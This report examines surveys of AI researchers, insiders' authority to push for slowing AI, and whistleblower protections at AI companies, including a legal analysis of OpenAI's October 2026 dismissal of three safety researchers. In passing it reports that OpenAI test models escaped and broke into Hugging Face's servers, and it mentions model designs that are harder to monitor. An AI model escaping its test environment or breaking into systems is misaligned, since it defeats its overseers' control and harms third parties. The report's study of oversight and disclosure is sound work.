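People choose whether to sign a statement, so the number of signatures doesn't measure what researchers in general believe. Even if all 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only 22% of its 5,300 employees. Surveys measure the field's views better, although they mostly reach academics, and all the surveys below predate the incidents of 2026.

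A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 covered 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom Pew found through conference programmes. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. But more than half had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and more than half had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Experts at universities trusted companies less than experts at companies did.

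Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, an argument about AI's dangers which holds that systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as power.

The largest of these surveys is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues and received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. But about 35% wanted AI progress to be slower over the next five years, and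 about 38% wanted it to be faster. Many researchers evidently took the risk seriously without wanting to slow down, so the survey supports the 2023 statement better than it supports pacing.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, to which 524 people, or 17% of those contacted, replied. Most opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Respondents placed the most trust in scientific and international organisations to manage AI in the public interest, less in most Western technology companies, and very little in national militaries. A 2020 survey of 160 American AI professionals by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most felt positive or neutral about projects funded by the Pentagon. Opposition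 to weapons that choose their own targets seems much more common than opposition to military work in general.

The surveys had response rates of 15% and 17%, so researchers who worry about AI may be overrepresented or underrepresented in the results. But the surveys at least invited a defined group, including people who would never have signed a petition.

### Whether warnings change public opinion

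A post that reaches 100 million people may persuade very few of them. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about catastrophic risk from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, then measured their concerns.

In experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against the common objection that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. It is weaker evidence that expert warnings work, because the experiments varied the subject of the headline rather than who gave the warning. Concern right after reading a headline may also fade before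 it affects how anyone votes.

### Who gave researchers the authority

Researchers often see a danger before anyone else because they work with models the public has never used. But nobody elected them, and many own shares whose value depends on what governments decide. Karpf (2026) makes this objection to Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that society should not trust the industry to police itself.

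Researchers at leading AI companies have a conflict of interest when they call for a slowdown, because it can protect their company's lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Owning shares can also give staff a reason to play down risks that might alarm investors or lead to costly rules. Financial interest is therefore a reason to check researchers' claims, but it doesn't show which way they are biased.

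Whether researchers need a mandate depends on what they are doing. Those who warn the public leave the decision to others, and a democracy needs people with inside knowledge to speak up. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked a government to act, and according to Stanciuc, part of Coxon's complaint was that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Researchers who threaten to resign to block a policy are claiming more than the right to be heard. So are executives who set the pace of development among themselves, and they have no better mandate than their staff.

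Officials in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies are inconsistent, opposing proposals at some points and supporting them at others, partly because researchers keep challenging company strategy. A government can't rely on an executive's promise if employees may undo it. OpenAI backed an independent auditing bill in California only at the last moment, and researchers also complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

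The best defence of a company that changes its position is that positions should change when the evidence does. In 2023, Amodei thought slowing AI development made little sense. Models could not yet act coherently in the world, and there was less to learn from studying them. He changed his mind once they could carry out cyberattacks and help build their successors. A government that wants companies to behave dependably can also pass a law, which would bind them even if their staff changed their minds.

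This reply is less convincing when staff obstruct a deal that both their employer and an elected government want. Even then, the staff are withholding only their own work, and the government can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms.

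## What happens when insiders report danger, and what the law protects

Researchers can sign a public statement to say what they believe, but an insider can also disclose evidence, such as the result of a failed safety test. Disclosure can work even when it comes from one person whom the company could easily replace, so it gives some power to junior staff whose resignations would change nothing.

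A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to managers, a regulator or the public. Most American whistleblower statutes protect only people who report lawbreaking, and few laws yet regulate the most serious risks from AI. An employee who reports that a model is dangerous could therefore have no legal remedy if the company retaliates by firing, demoting or otherwise penalizing them.

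### Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it. He refused, even though this put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox revealed the agreements that May, OpenAI stopped using them and told former staff that they would keep their vested shares. Kokotajlo owed this result to press coverage, because the law gave him little protection.

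In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak duties to tell governments what they know. They wrote that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But they said confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet, and ordinary whistleblower law did not protect employees who warned about risks that were still legal.

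The signatories asked companies to do four things:

1. Stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and never punish such criticism by withholding shares or pay that people have earned.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
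4. Refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Companies have made the most progress on non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI dropped its agreements, and Anthropic said in July 2024 that it was removing such terms from its severance contracts and would not enforce old ones against people with safety concerns. Google did not plan changes to DeepMind's clause until 2026. Progress on anonymous reporting is partial, because reports mainly go to the companies' own managers and boards, not to an independent organisation. Some employees criticise their employers in public, but no leading company appears to have promised not to punish staff who publish confidential information as a last resort.

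### What companies promise their own staff

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after insiders complained that its contracts seemed to require them to get permission before contacting regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred such contact. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) criticised the policy for giving few specific guarantees and for sending complaints through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

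OpenAI has since revised the policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, found that the new version makes AI safety a separate category of concern, with its own reviewers. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. Anthropic's policy, published in December 2025, is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, which is why AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial. The policy would be less useful to an employee worried about a danger that those rules overlook.

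*AI Companies*, by the nonprofit AIWI, rated OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral before Anthropic's policy came out. It found that none of the six published figures on how many reports they received or what happened to the people who made them. By contrast, a 2024 study that AIWI cites found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies published whistleblowing statistics. Without such figures, outsiders can't check whether a company keeps its promises.

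AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies, and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's system for reporting concerns. Some suspected that reporting would be useless or a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically heard about anyone who took whistleblowing training. AIWI campaigns on this issue and gives no percentages, so its interviews show that distrust exists but not how common it is.

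### Four sets of rules

Company promises matter less where the law gives employees rights. The table compares three laws in force with the leading federal proposal.

| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of the law itself | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees |
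| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, penalties |
| European Union, Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Company channels, authorities, and in some cases the public | Compensation and interim relief, through national courts |
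| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Federal lawbreaking, security flaws, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

California also has an older law that protects workers in any industry. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it covers reports of legal violations made inside a company or to a government agency. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, added protection for reports of danger, but only if the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

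New York has no such threshold. It protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", even if no law has been broken. Federal employees have had a similar protection for decades, and according to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic before an employee may report it. The word "specific" still excludes many concerns. For example, a researcher who thinks superintelligent AI might one day kill everyone would probably not be protected without evidence about a particular system or decision.

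The European Union protects people who report lawbreaking, and its AI Act has made more dangers unlawful. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can be a breach. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of such breaches since August 2026. The EU launched a tool for sending these reports securely in November 2025.

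Federal law also protects some AI workers incidentally. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud and other harm to shareholders. With Anthropic's stock-market listing, the act should therefore protect an employee who reports that the company misled investors about safety, but not one who reports a danger that the company had disclosed honestly.

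### An employee who foresaw an escape

The OpenAI test models that escaped in 2026 broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an OpenAI employee in California had believed beforehand that an escape was likely, and had told a manager and then the state attorney general. Suppose also that OpenAI had dismissed the employee a month later.

California's older law would protect the employee only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the report revealed a legal violation. Breaking into a company's servers is illegal, but the employee reported weak test security before any break-in, and weak security may be legal.

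Under SB 53, the employee's job would have to involve assessing or managing such risks, and the danger would have to meet the threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. Suppose the employee thought an escape was 60% likely but put the chance of billion-dollar damage at 1%. The statute covers a "foreseeable and material" risk without setting a minimum percentage, so the employee could not know in advance whether 1% was enough. It would be safer to show that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks and protects reports of breaches whatever the likely damage.

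New York's law would be more favourable to someone employed there. Federal courts applying the "substantial and specific" standard look at how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. If a New York court did the same, the likely escape of a model already being tested would meet the first two criteria. The employee might struggle to meet the third, because a break-in at a software company is not obviously a danger to public health or safety. The employee would also normally have to try to alert OpenAI before going to a public body.

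An employee in Ireland could argue that OpenAI had failed to reduce a systemic risk, as the AI Act requires. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so OpenAI might reply that the duties do not cover an unreleased model.

The federal bill would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. However, the employee would also have to reasonably believe that OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately. OpenAI could point to the isolated test environment as its response, even though the employee's complaint was that it would not stay isolated. The bill's separate protection for reporting security flaws probably would not help much, because it covers flaws that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire the technology.

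### The federal bill and its critics

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to committee. The bill would protect workers who report danger, which the Institute for Law & AI considers the bill's most important feature because it fills a gap in existing law. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to make workers give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration.

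In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier because they opposed the war in Iran. The watchdog group POGO (2026) wrote in September that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only its committee's text. The Grassley–Coons amendment would then get no vote on the Senate floor, and the negotiators would decide whether to include it. The two versions were still separate in mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). There is no sign that Congress had enacted either the amendment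 or the original bill by the start of December.

Supporters of the bill also want to change it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. The phrase would require a worker to prove two things instead of one, and would let a company use even a token response as a defence. They recommend deleting it.

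They also want to protect outside evaluators, who test models for AI companies but often have no employment contract with them. The history of Sarbanes-Oxley supports their concern. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that law, many because the worker's employer was a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries.

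Gitau and colleagues would add explicit protection for shares and visas. Double back pay may be poor compensation for a researcher whose unvested shares are worth far more than their salary, and a foreign worker who loses a job may also have to leave the country. The bill protects reports to officials and managers but not to journalists, a gap that would have mattered to Kokotajlo, who wanted to warn the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

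The main argument against laws with whistleblower protections is that they could expose trade secrets. AI companies have lobbied against such laws on those grounds, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. Anthropic nevertheless supported SB 53. Executives also worry that broad protection would make their companies unmanageable, Transformer reports. For instance, an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could make a report first and then call the firing retaliation.

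Confidentiality serves safety as well as profit. A description of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and stolen training methods could help a less careful developer catch up. The Right to Warn signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But these concerns apply much more to press leaks than to private reports to a regulator, the kind the federal bill would protect. Federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but it has no equivalent for reporting a danger that is legal.

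### The dismissals of October 2026

Shortly after Brockman dropped his donation, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October a spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

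The researchers gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni (2026), in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three quite different situations:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to it was his job and the company was still writing its rules for the investigation.
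- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

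All three deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs, an example of how disclosure can harm safety work.

After they published the letter, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said the three had broken clear policies but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and Balesni may have followed normal practice among safety staff while breaking a written rule that managers had rarely enforced. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would resolve the dispute.

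In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to change its practices but make no legal claim. If they sued, they would first have to show that they had made a protected report. METR is a private nonprofit, so sharing information with it is not the same as reporting to a regulator. American whistleblower laws also generally do not protect posts on social media. Balesni's discussions with executives might count if he had warned them about a danger or a breach that the law covers. Wang's account of the email does not describe a report of danger, so she would need to identify another warning she had given.

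The rest of the case would depend on the law:

- **SB 53:** They would have to show that they reasonably believed they were reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and that the report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.
- **New York:** They would have to show that OpenAI dismissed them because they had reported lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it had other grounds.
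- **European Union:** They would have to show that they had reported a breach of EU law and then suffered harm. The court would presume retaliation unless OpenAI proved that it had good reasons for the dismissal.
- **The federal bill:** The burden of proof would be divided as in SB 53. The danger would not have to be catastrophic, but they would need a reasonable belief that OpenAI had failed to respond to it appropriately.

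Mishandling sensitive information could be a valid reason for dismissal under any of these laws. The strongest evidence against OpenAI would be that it tolerated similar conduct from employees who had not raised concerns.

The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up, whatever a court decided. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may deal with safety organisations. Clear rules would help even if the company was right to dismiss the researchers.

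### Why the known cases are an undercount

Most whistleblowers start inside their organisation. In the cases AIWI studied from AI and other technology companies, most people had raised their concerns internally first, and usually went outside only after that failed. Three-quarters of the recipients of whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission in its 2021 financial year had also first tried to solve the problem internally. Outsiders therefore miss many reports, just as they miss disputes that end in private.

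Retaliation is even harder to count. A company can pass someone over for promotion or move them to a less important project without mentioning their complaint. Private arbitration and confidential settlements hide some disputes. People who can't risk losing their shares or their visa may never report anything, so the known cases probably overrepresent people with savings and good job prospects.

Even when a dismissal is public, it can be impossible to tell whether it was retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. It would be a mistake to count every such case as retaliation, or to count only those a worker has proved in court. Figures on reports should improve from 2027, when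 SB 53 requires California's attorney general to begin publishing anonymized annual summaries of the reports the office receives from AI company employees.
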